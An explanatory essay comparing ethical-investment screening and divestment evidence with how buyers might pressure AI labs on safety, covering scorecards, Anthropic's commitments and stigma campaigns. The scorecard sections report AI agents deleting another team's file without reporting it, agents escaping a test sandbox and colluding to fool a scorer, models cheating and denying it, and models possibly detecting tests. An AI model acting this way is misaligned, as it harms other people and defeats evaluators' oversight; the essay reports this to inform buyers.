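Those companies did not behave noticeably better afterwards. Their pollution rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. The proportion of women on their boards rose by 0.4 percentage points, which would be statistically significant in a study of that measure alone. But with 18 measures, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will look significant by accident, and after correcting for this the researchers found no significant change in any. The main measures showed no effect after two or three years either. Of the 134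 funds whose documents Heath and colleagues read, 108 said they pressed companies to improve, but money going to those funds made no more difference than money going to the rest.

The test could reliably detect a change in pollution of about 18% or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. Ethical funds also owned an average of only 0.27% of a company's shares, or $27 million of a company worth $10 billion. Even if all those funds had grown by 23%, they would have bought only another $6 million. The study is therefore good evidence that small, unexplained purchases achieve little, but it doesn't show what a large investor could achieve by setting conditions.

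### Telling a company what to fix

Companies in FTSE's index knew the standard, the deadline and the penalty, and they could ask FTSE what the standard meant. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange group that owns FTSE, attributes the index's influence to gradually rising standards and grace periods, and says chief executives get 12 months' notice before a removal. Researchers have had trouble separating the effect of dialogue with FTSE from that of the threat of removal, because the same companies received both. Rodionova's thesis suggests that their relative effects vary. For the climate standards, dialogue seemed to have more effect than the threat.

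An organisation that quietly gives its $1 million contract to the lab it judges safest is in the same position as the ethical funds. The winning lab gains a customer but may not know why. The other labs don't learn what they would have to change, or even that the organisation considered them. To act more like FTSE, the organisation could tell each lab which safety measure it requires and by what date, then move its contract if its supplier misses the deadline.

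FTSE4Good also sets a minimum standard rather than ranking companies, so the strongest evidence that screening changes conduct supports minimum standards more directly than it supports picking the leader. Among the five cement makers, a buyer who always chooses the top scorer would buy from Alder, which has 82 points to Birch's 67. Alder could let its score fall to 68 and still keep the business. A minimum score of 80 would give Alder a reason not to fall below it, though Birch might give up if it thought 80 was out of reach.

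The FTSE studies are more encouraging for small buyers, because companies responded even though little money was at stake. Berk and van Binsbergen found that joining one of FTSE's ethical indices barely moved a company's share price. Reputation probably mattered more. When the index dropped Toyota in 2007 over labour rights, several Japanese newspapers reported it. A lab that loses a $1 million customer faces no such embarrassment unless the customer is well known or publishes its reasons. Labs would face a threat closer to FTSE's if many buyers used one public list of approved suppliers.

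But companies could satisfy FTSE fairly cheaply, by writing policies, training staff and auditing their own work. A lab might likewise publish its test results if customers asked. The studies give much less reason to expect it to postpone training its next model and risk losing its lead over its competitors.

### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has tried to turn a reputation for safety into a commercial advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the aim as making safety something AI companies compete on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates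 do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

Like a letter from FTSE, the recruit's message shows a company what it has lost through its conduct. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and the studies of FTSE4Good and ethical funds didn't test whether rivals copy a leader.

Anthropic's commitments have changed while it has held this reputation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required safeguards to keep pace with each advance in a model's capabilities and committed the company to pause training if they fell behind. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models. The standard no longer covered theft by certain employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

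A larger revision of the policy, version 3.0, followed in February 2026 and dropped the firm promise to pause unilaterally. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added a published safety plan and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Critics replied that Anthropic had abandoned the promise just when it might have begun to constrain the company.

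A customer who had chosen Anthropic for the original promise now had to decide whether to stay. Under a best-in-class screen, the revision alone was not a reason to leave, as long as Anthropic still compared well with its rivals. A customer whose minimum standard included a binding promise to pause would have had to drop Anthropic.

### A six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing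 its models to other work, including alignment.

In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

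The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research becomes automated | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
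| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research becomes automated | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |

The first estimate is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continued. When pretraining begins in January, it can use what the researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

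Critics thought these steps were far too small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new measures to slowing down to 85 km/h.

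Anthropic had temporarily changed its pace before November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns across all the leading labs that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of ad hoc decisions. An index with published standards and fixed review dates gives investors something closer to what Adler wanted.

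The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days measures only how far the postponement slows progress, whereas Amodei said its purpose was to improve the next model's security and alignment. Two or three days is very little for a buyer worried about the pace of the whole industry, but a buyer worried mainly about careless work would want to know what the extra time and staff achieved.

Neither the weaker promise in February nor the delay in November shows what effect Anthropic's customers had. Revenue from customers who valued safety may have made the delay easier to afford, but competition for customers may equally have made a promise to stop harder to keep. Mackenzie and colleagues could compare FTSE's members with 658 companies that received no letter, but no one can observe how Anthropic would have acted without safety-minded customers. Buyers could produce better evidence by asking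 some labs, but not others, for the same safety measure by the same date, then recording which labs adopted it.

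## Whether ratings can identify the best company in a sector

Ethical investors usually rely on rating firms to identify the best companies in a sector. An AI buyer who wants to buy from the safest lab is in much the same position, since few customers can inspect a lab's testing themselves. But rating firms often disagree about which companies lead. They have also given high marks to companies that were causing serious harm or were about to.

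### Scope, measurement and weights

To build an ESG rating, a rating agency first decides the rating's scope, which is the set of aspects of a company's conduct it will include, such as water use, lobbying or labour practices. It then chooses indicators to measure each aspect. For labour practices, it might count how many workers leave each year or take the company to court. It weights the results by importance and combines them into a single score.

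*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ratings, including those of MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global, using both the scores and the 709 indicators behind them. One firm used 38 indicators and another used 282. The paper sorted the indicators into 64 categories, only ten of which appeared in all six ratings. Energy, worker safety and water were among the ten, but taxes were not.

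For the 924 companies that all six firms rated in 2014, the correlation between any two firms' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If scores follow a bell curve, two firms with a correlation of 0.54 will put a random pair of companies in the same order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Credit ratings, which measure how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of 0.99.

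The disagreement is a particular problem for best-in-class investors. Berg and colleagues give the example of a company that Sustainalytics places in its top tenth but other firms may score below average. The firms agreed least about governance, where the average correlation between their ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental scores.

To find out why the ratings differ, the researchers estimated how much weight each firm gave to each category. Their estimates reproduced the original ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, so they could separate the sources of disagreement:

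| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Measuring the same category differently | 56% |
| Including different categories | 38% |
| Giving categories different weights | 6% |

The results were similar with 2017 data and with a different set of categories. However, some categories are broad. One firm has 21 indicators for supply chains and another has three, so some of the difference attributed to measurement may be a difference in scope.

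Measurement is also subject to a halo effect, in which a company that scores well with a rating firm in one category tends to score well with that firm in the others. This effect explains 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category. Berg and colleagues suggest that how rating firms organise their work may be one cause.

### How two raters can pick different winners

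Weights account for little of the disagreement between ratings in practice, but different weights alone can reverse a ranking. Two hypothetical rating firms, Kestrel and Plover, might agree exactly on how the cement makers Alder and Birch perform on emissions, worker safety and governance. They could still rank the two companies in opposite order if Kestrel gives most weight to emissions and Plover gives most to the other two categories.

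| | Alder | Birch | Kestrel's weight | Plover's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 90 | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Worker safety | 50 | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| Governance | 60 | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| **Kestrel's rating** | **76** | **68** | | |
| **Plover's rating** | **62** | **76** | | |

Kestrel rates Alder best in class, while Plover gives that rating to Birch. An investor who can see the category scores can choose between them by weighting the categories to match their own priorities.

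Differences in measurement are harder to settle. Suppose Plover adopts Kestrel's weights but judges emissions by each company's plans for new kilns, while Kestrel uses the present kilns' emissions. If Plover gives Alder 60 for emissions and Birch 90, Birch wins overall by 86 to 58. The investor has to decide whether plans or present emissions are better evidence, and may not know that the rating firms measured different things.

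Berg and colleagues point out that mixed signals from ratings also give a company less reason to improve, because it can't tell which actions investors will reward. Tilting is already difficult when investors can't see whether a company has really reformed, and these mixed signals make it harder.

### High scores for companies that exclusion lists bar

Even if the raters agreed, a high score wouldn't mean that a company stayed out of harmful business. In *ESG scores vs. ESG exclusionary screening*, Porteu de La Morandière, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for 387 American and 130 European share indices. To reduce disagreement, they combined scores from more than five asset managers for each company. They checked the indices against widely shared exclusion criteria, which cover both activities, such as making controversial weapons, and conduct, such as corruption.

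Of the 97 American indices with the highest ESG scores, 41 had more than 8% in companies that the exclusion criteria would bar. In Europe, about 10% of the companies with the highest scores failed the exclusion criteria. A company can raise its combined score through good governance and treatment of staff even if its main product is harmful.

Scores and exclusions still overlap, since excluded companies tended to have lower scores. The strictest exclusions raised the average score of American indices by up to 5 points out of 100, but exclusions had little effect on indices that already had high scores. Porteu de La Morandière and colleagues therefore treat the two methods as complementary. An investor could exclude companies involved in certain activities and then choose the best of the rest.

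### BP and Volkswagen

In April 2010 an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest accidental oil spill at sea. BP was then a member of the Dow Jones Sustainability indices, which use best-in-class screening. The indices' managers removed BP about six weeks after the explosion.

BP had plausible reasons to score well. It had acknowledged climate change earlier than most oil companies, invested in solar power and published a great deal about its environmental management. The assessment behind the indices relied heavily on a questionnaire that companies filled in themselves. But BP's poor safety record was public. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers in 2005, and in October 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record $87 million fine because BP had not fixed hazards there.

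A single disaster doesn't prove that a rating was wrong, since a careful company can also be unlucky, but BP's earlier accidents make bad luck a less convincing explanation. When a score averages many subjects, good climate reporting can offset weak protection against explosions, even though the reporting doesn't make an explosion less likely.

The Volkswagen case is clearer because the company was cheating while the raters assessed it. In September 2015, the same indices named Volkswagen the leader of the car industry, with top marks for its compliance rules and climate strategy. About a week later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen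 said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the indices dropped the company in October.

The raters had correctly credited Volkswagen with having rules against misconduct, but those rules hadn't stopped the fraud. The raters didn't test the cars, but researchers at West Virginia University did, by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Their results, published in 2014, prompted the official investigation.

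### A scorecard for labs and a scorecard for models

AI buyers can use two kinds of evidence. One leading scorecard rates labs mainly on what they disclose about their practices, while another is based on tests of what their models do.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its July edition covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compiled public documents, press reports and the results of outside safety tests, and sent each company 35 questions. Five companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai.

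Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A to F, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
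| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall grade** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |
| **Overall score (A = 4.0)** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. A "safety framework" is a lab's published set of rules for identifying and managing dangerous capabilities.

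The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, tests models directly on 17 benchmarks, including attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Its "reward hacking" test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

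Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios of this kind and repeats each variant five times:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
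| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

### Different leaders for different questions

A buyer could defend any of three labs as best in class, because the leader varies by scorecard. Anthropic comes first in the index, while OpenAI's models cheat least in Gray Swan's test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan benchmark, which measures how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

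Changing the weights wouldn't remove much of this disagreement. In the Future of Life Institute index, Anthropic has the highest score in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI is slightly ahead although both get a C+. Anthropic would stay first unless a buyer put almost all the weight on risk assessment. The two scorecards differ because one mostly measures how a company is run and the other measures how a particular model behaves. In the terms Berg and colleagues use for ESG ratings, they differ in scope and measurement.

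Gray Swan's results also vary widely within a single lab. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and one Google model scored 8.0% while another scored 62.8%. A buyer who wants an agent that won't delete other people's files should compare models. One model's score is weaker evidence for a buyer who wants to reward a lab's conduct, because the lab may soon replace that model with one that behaves differently.

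The gap between Astra's 0.8% and Fable's 4.1% is weaker evidence than the gap between either model and Grok, because the estimates are imprecise. In 125 runs, one case of cheating would be 0.8% and five would be 4%. For Opus 5.5, which has the same score as Fable, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's scenarios also contain opportunities to cheat that many real tasks lack. If agents did cheat as often in daily use, the gap would matter, because in 10,000 tasks a year Astra would cheat 80 times and Fable 410 times.

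A good score on these scenarios also doesn't rule out much worse conduct elsewhere. In July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Astra came out in November, so its low score might reflect a real improvement, but a few months is a short record. The July index doesn't cover the attack, because its evidence ends in June.

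### What the raters depend on

The index has the weakness that the BP case exposed. Companies decide what to publish, and the Future of Life Institute can't check their claims independently, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't assess how well labs protect their models from theft, because labs rarely disclose what they spend on this protection. A secretive lab with good practices could score worse than an open lab with mediocre ones.

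Some indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its aims. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A buyer who disagrees with that statement can't recalculate the grades without the indicator, because reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential. This confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking how far the seven reviewers agreed, or whether the halo effect in ESG ratings also affects theirs.

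Gray Swan depends much less on what labs disclose, because it writes and runs the tests itself. It keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. But as in the Volkswagen case, a model could get a good score without being safe if it detected the test and behaved better while it lasted. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this if the model can tell from the situation that it is being tested.

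A rater's funding may also influence its ratings. Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas companies pay for their own credit ratings and may shop around for a generous one. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with some of the companies it ranks. The Future of Life Institute relies on donations, and it gave Elon Musk's company xAI an F even though Musk is a past donor.

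Donations from a lab's employees can tie an evaluator to the lab even when the lab itself pays nothing. Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and it refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. Because it discloses these sources, readers can judge the risk of bias.

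### Anthropic's "high risk" label

Conventional ESG analysis now covers AI labs too. In November 2026, Anthropic was approaching its initial public offering with a "high risk" label. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers and investors saw ESG risks in the company's business model and finances, having already raised concerns about its governance and transparency.

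A first place in the safety index and a "high risk" label don't necessarily contradict each other. ESG risk ratings usually estimate how much environmental, social and governance problems could cost a company's shareholders. A lab could be risky for shareholders because customers might sue it or governments might restrict its products, even if it took more care than its rivals. A lab could also be a safe investment while imposing large risks on everyone else. A buyer can't infer from the label alone that Anthropic is worse than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because that would require ratings of all three labs on the same scale.

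Anthropic's result in the index is a closer parallel to EDHEC's finding about high scores. The company has the best grade for current harms, an area that now includes military use of AI, yet reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and its chief executive said the reported use didn't cross the company's limits because a human made the final decision. A buyer who excludes all military suppliers would still have to reject Anthropic, the top-ranked lab.

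### The best of a weak field

A ranking shows which lab is ahead, but the leader may still be far from safe. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute index both ranked companies and graded them against fixed standards, so a buyer can see both. Anthropic received a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, where no company did better. Reviewers called the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

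Two of the reviewers were just as critical in public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said on the Future of Life Institute website that companies had backed away from promises to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, and now planned to release them even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Among other things, the institute advises Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

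Tests of AI models support a similar conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Any ranking of those five would have put a model that cheats in first place.

The buyer's choice of rule therefore matters a great deal. These are the results of applying several rules to the same index:

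| Rule | Labs that pass |
|---|---|
| The highest score | Anthropic |
| Better than the median, or better than average | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| At least a C overall | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| At least a B overall | None |
| At least a C for existential safety | None |

Meta passes the usual test for best-in-class screening with a D+ because most of the other companies scored even lower. But a buyer who requires a B would buy from none of these labs, just like a buyer who excludes them all on principle. The two buyers would choose differently only if a lab raised its grade to a B, because the first would then buy from it.

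A company's rank can also improve without any change in its conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+ in the previous edition. OpenAI has since fallen to a C, so Anthropic, still at C+, now has a clear lead on letter grades. Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade this time and only Meta received a higher one, a decline that a buyer would miss by looking only at which company ranked first.

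The absolute grades have their own weakness, because there is no agreed standard for how much safety deserves a B. The institute chose the panel, which includes prominent critics of the industry. A more lenient panel might have raised every lab by a full grade without changing their order. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A buyer with a minimum standard would do better to name specific requirements, such as outside testing before release, than to rely on a letter grade.

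### Why a noisy ranking can still help

Berg and colleagues say their findings don't make measuring ESG performance futile. In a later paper, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) conclude that the scores contain a real signal, especially in how they relate to share returns. They oppose forcing all raters to use one standard, because that would entrench an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage better research.

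Suppose each ESG rating reflects a company's true conduct plus random errors that other raters don't share. If any two ratings have the average correlation of 0.54, a rough calculation shows that a single rating will pick the better of two random companies about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. An average of all six ratings will do so about 89% of the time.

Random errors in a rating will often reverse the order of two nearly equal companies, but choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. They will seldom put a very bad company ahead of a very good one. If Anthropic and OpenAI are about equally careful, for example, a buyer loses little by guessing between them. xAI ranks near the bottom of both scorecards, so a buyer has more reason to trust that result than either scorecard's top ranking.

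The calculation fails when the raters make the same error. Volkswagen's rigged tests would have misled every rater that relied on official emissions figures, and averaging their ratings wouldn't have helped. AI scorecards that all depended on labs' own safety reports would have the same problem, so a buyer learns more from a different kind of evidence than from another such scorecard. For that reason, the index and Gray Swan's tests are useful together even though they disagree.

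Better rankings would help a buyer choose among the labs, but they would help much less in deciding whether to pay any of them. For that, the buyer needs to know how much harm the leading lab might do, which even a perfect ranking wouldn't show.

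## Exclusion as stigma in the apartheid, tobacco, weapons and fossil-fuel campaigns

Someone might refuse to buy from any frontier lab, hoping to damage the industry's reputation even though the refusal would barely affect the labs' finances. They would be reasoning that an industry becomes disreputable when respected institutions publicly reject it, which makes it easier for politicians to tax, restrict or ban what it does. In IR Impact's *Divestment campaign update* (2015), Brett Fleishman, an analyst at the climate group 350.org, described this as the main aim of fossil-fuel divestment.

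### How a campaign spreads

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, compared the fossil-fuel campaign with nine earlier ones. They expected divestment to have little effect on share prices and considered stigma a far greater threat to the companies. In their account, a campaign grows in three waves:

1. A few organisations with a strong moral objection sell their shares. The sums are small, but the sales attract publicity.
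2. Universities, cities and some public institutions follow. A famous name such as Harvard can bring in many others.
3. The campaign spreads abroad and reaches large pension funds and ordinary investors.

Ansar and colleagues also describe six stages of stigma, drawn from research by Devers, Dewett and Belsito. People first notice conduct that breaks a social norm and hold the company responsible. They reject its explanation, form a view of what the conduct reveals about the company, and start to penalise it. Eventually one bad image outweighs everything else they know about it. In the last stage, customers, suppliers, employees and governments change how they deal with the company. The process can end early if people accept the company's explanation or impose no penalty.

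A campaign can lower a share price this way even if few investors sell on moral grounds. Suppose a share is worth $100, and the campaign convinces investors that a law halving the company's profits has a 20% chance of passing. The share is then worth about $90.

Stigma attaches to a whole category of companies, whereas best-in-class screening requires people to distinguish between them. But Ansar and colleagues expect stigma to affect companies unevenly, with some escaping it by distancing themselves from the rest and a few that fail to change becoming scapegoats.

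### South Africa

In 1980 Protestant and Catholic churches pledged to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa. In 1986 and 1987 Harvard and Columbia sold shares in companies that operated there. The US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto in 1986, restricting exports and loans to the country. The British bank Barclays later stopped lending there.

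Share prices barely reacted, as Teoh and colleagues found, but South Africa had more trouble borrowing. In August 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan told its South African customers it would not renew their loans, and most other American banks soon did the same. Debt due within a year rose from 56% of the country's total debt in 1982 to 82% in 1986, so South Africa had to keep finding lenders willing to renew it.

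Banks also had commercial reasons to leave. The government had declared a state of emergency in July 1985 as unrest spread, and several other countries had debt crises in the same decade. Ansar and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. The most famous university sales happened at about the same time as the 1986 law, so they can't explain much of it, and earlier campaigning is a more plausible cause.

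Divestment is even harder to credit with the fall of apartheid, which came after decades of protest, strikes and armed resistance inside South Africa, and as the Cold War was ending. Lansing and Kuruvilla, quoted by Ansar and colleagues, argued that sanctions and corporate withdrawals had strengthened white economic power.

Revlon's case is closer to an AI buyer's position. According to Ansar and colleagues, the cosmetics company gave up its South African business because customer groups credibly threatened a boycott. Revlon could satisfy those customers by leaving one country, but a frontier lab would have to give up its main business to satisfy a buyer who objects to all frontier training.

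### Tobacco

Health organisations, including the American Cancer Society and the World Health Organization, gave up tobacco shares in the 1980s. Harvard announced in 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million of them, and several public pension funds followed later that decade. But only about 80 of roughly 1,000 institutions that might have sold their tobacco shares did so on a large scale. They sold about $5 billion in all, while the biggest tobacco companies were worth $500 billion in 2013.

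Meanwhile, governments raised cigarette taxes and restricted advertising, and American states won large settlements from tobacco companies. Meir Statman, a finance professor, argues that calls for divestment helped by rallying people to political action.

But important tobacco laws came before the divestment campaign. Ansar and colleagues trace the effects of stigma back to the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which took cigarette advertisements off American television and radio. Health organisations didn't start selling their tobacco shares until the 1980s. Medical evidence better explains the law, since the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer.

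Regulation also caused some of the divestment. Pension funds sold tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration had moved towards stricter regulation in 1994, which made the industry's profits less certain. Those sales followed the move towards regulation, so they are not evidence that divestment caused it.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2005 Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded several companies that made these weapons, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Belgium banned investment in such companies in 2007. In 2008 governments agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring them. More than 100 countries have joined.

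Investors' exclusions matched government bans more closely in the weapons campaign than in the other three. But Norway's government also led the negotiations for the treaty banning cluster munitions, so the exclusions and the treaty may reflect the same national conviction. Humanitarian groups had also been campaigning for a ban, and unexploded bombs from the 2006 war in Lebanon had drawn attention to the harm.

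The stigma had little effect on governments that thought they needed the weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Lithuania left it in 2025. The stigma also attached more to one product than to the companies that made it. Ansar and colleagues found that most arms makers had escaped public disapproval.

### Fossil fuels and the public debate

Students at Swarthmore College called for fossil-fuel divestment in 2010. The campaign grew quickly after July 2012, when Bill McKibben, the founder of 350.org, argued in *Rolling Stone* that companies' proven reserves held almost five times as much carbon as the world could safely burn. Universities, churches and cities made the first pledges.

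Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman tested whether the campaign had changed public debate in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019). They were looking for a radical flank effect, in which radicals change how the public sees moderates on the same side. The effect is negative if the radicals discredit the whole movement and positive if they make the moderates look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984 in a study of the civil rights movement, where Malcolm X made Martin Luther King's message seem moderate to many white Americans.

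Schifeling and Hoffman used software to analyse about 42,000 articles on climate change published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015. They mapped how the articles connected people and issues, and scored each issue by how central it was. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, the scores of traditionally liberal issues rose by an average of 97%, and the score for a carbon tax rose by 134%.

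The timing fits a positive effect. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) quotes a finding that divestment and liberal issues both rose sharply from late 2012 into 2013. Both slumped between late 2014 and mid-2015 but stayed above their earlier level.

The campaign's message also changed as it spread. Financial newspapers began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning reserves that companies might never be able to sell, and so did the governor of the Bank of England. Investors could worry about losing money on oil without accepting McKibben's description of the industry as a public enemy. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which attacked capitalism itself, had much less influence on the debate. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment* concludes that a radical position can be too extreme to influence the mainstream.

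Other events could account for some of the shift. Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey in October 2012, as the scores were rising, and severe weather was one of the issues that became more central. The scores also measure an issue's place in the news, not how many readers supported it. No federal carbon tax followed in the United States. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual, because one major party denied the problem altogether, and that the study ended before the 2016 election.

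### Pledges and new money for oil

Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues (2021), in *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?*, examined bank loans and new issues of shares and bonds in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. In countries with more divestment pledges, domestic oil and gas companies raised less money, and the difference was larger where environmental policy was strict.

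This could mean that stigma and regulation reinforce each other, or that public concern about the climate produces the pledges, the strict policies and the cautious banks. Cojoianu and colleagues also found that more finance went to oil and gas companies abroad, so part of the effect was a change of location. Francisco Ascui, one of the researchers, told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) that oil and gas finance worldwide had still grown by more than 8% a year since 2008, a rate at which it doubles in about nine years.

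Oil companies took the campaign seriously. According to S&P Global, Shell warned in its 2018 annual report that divestment could materially harm its share price and access to capital. But companies list many risks that never materialise, so the warning is better evidence that Shell had noticed the campaign than that the campaign had hurt it.

### Norway's public list

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, is the largest in the world. Until November 2025, it excluded companies through a public procedure. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and advised Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund. The bank made the final decision. The fund had to exclude makers of tobacco, cannabis and certain weapons. It could also exclude companies for conduct such as corruption or abuse of workers, but only after the Council had let them comment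 on a draft of its recommendation. The Council and the bank published their conclusions.

The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that the bank excluded 88 companies on its advice in those years. By the end of 2025 the bank had also excluded 65 coal companies under a separate rule. The Council reviewed excluded companies every year, and 20 of them returned to the fund during the period because the reason for excluding them no longer applied. The Council learned that companies didn't always follow their written policies, so it asked for evidence such as action plans and whistleblowing reports.

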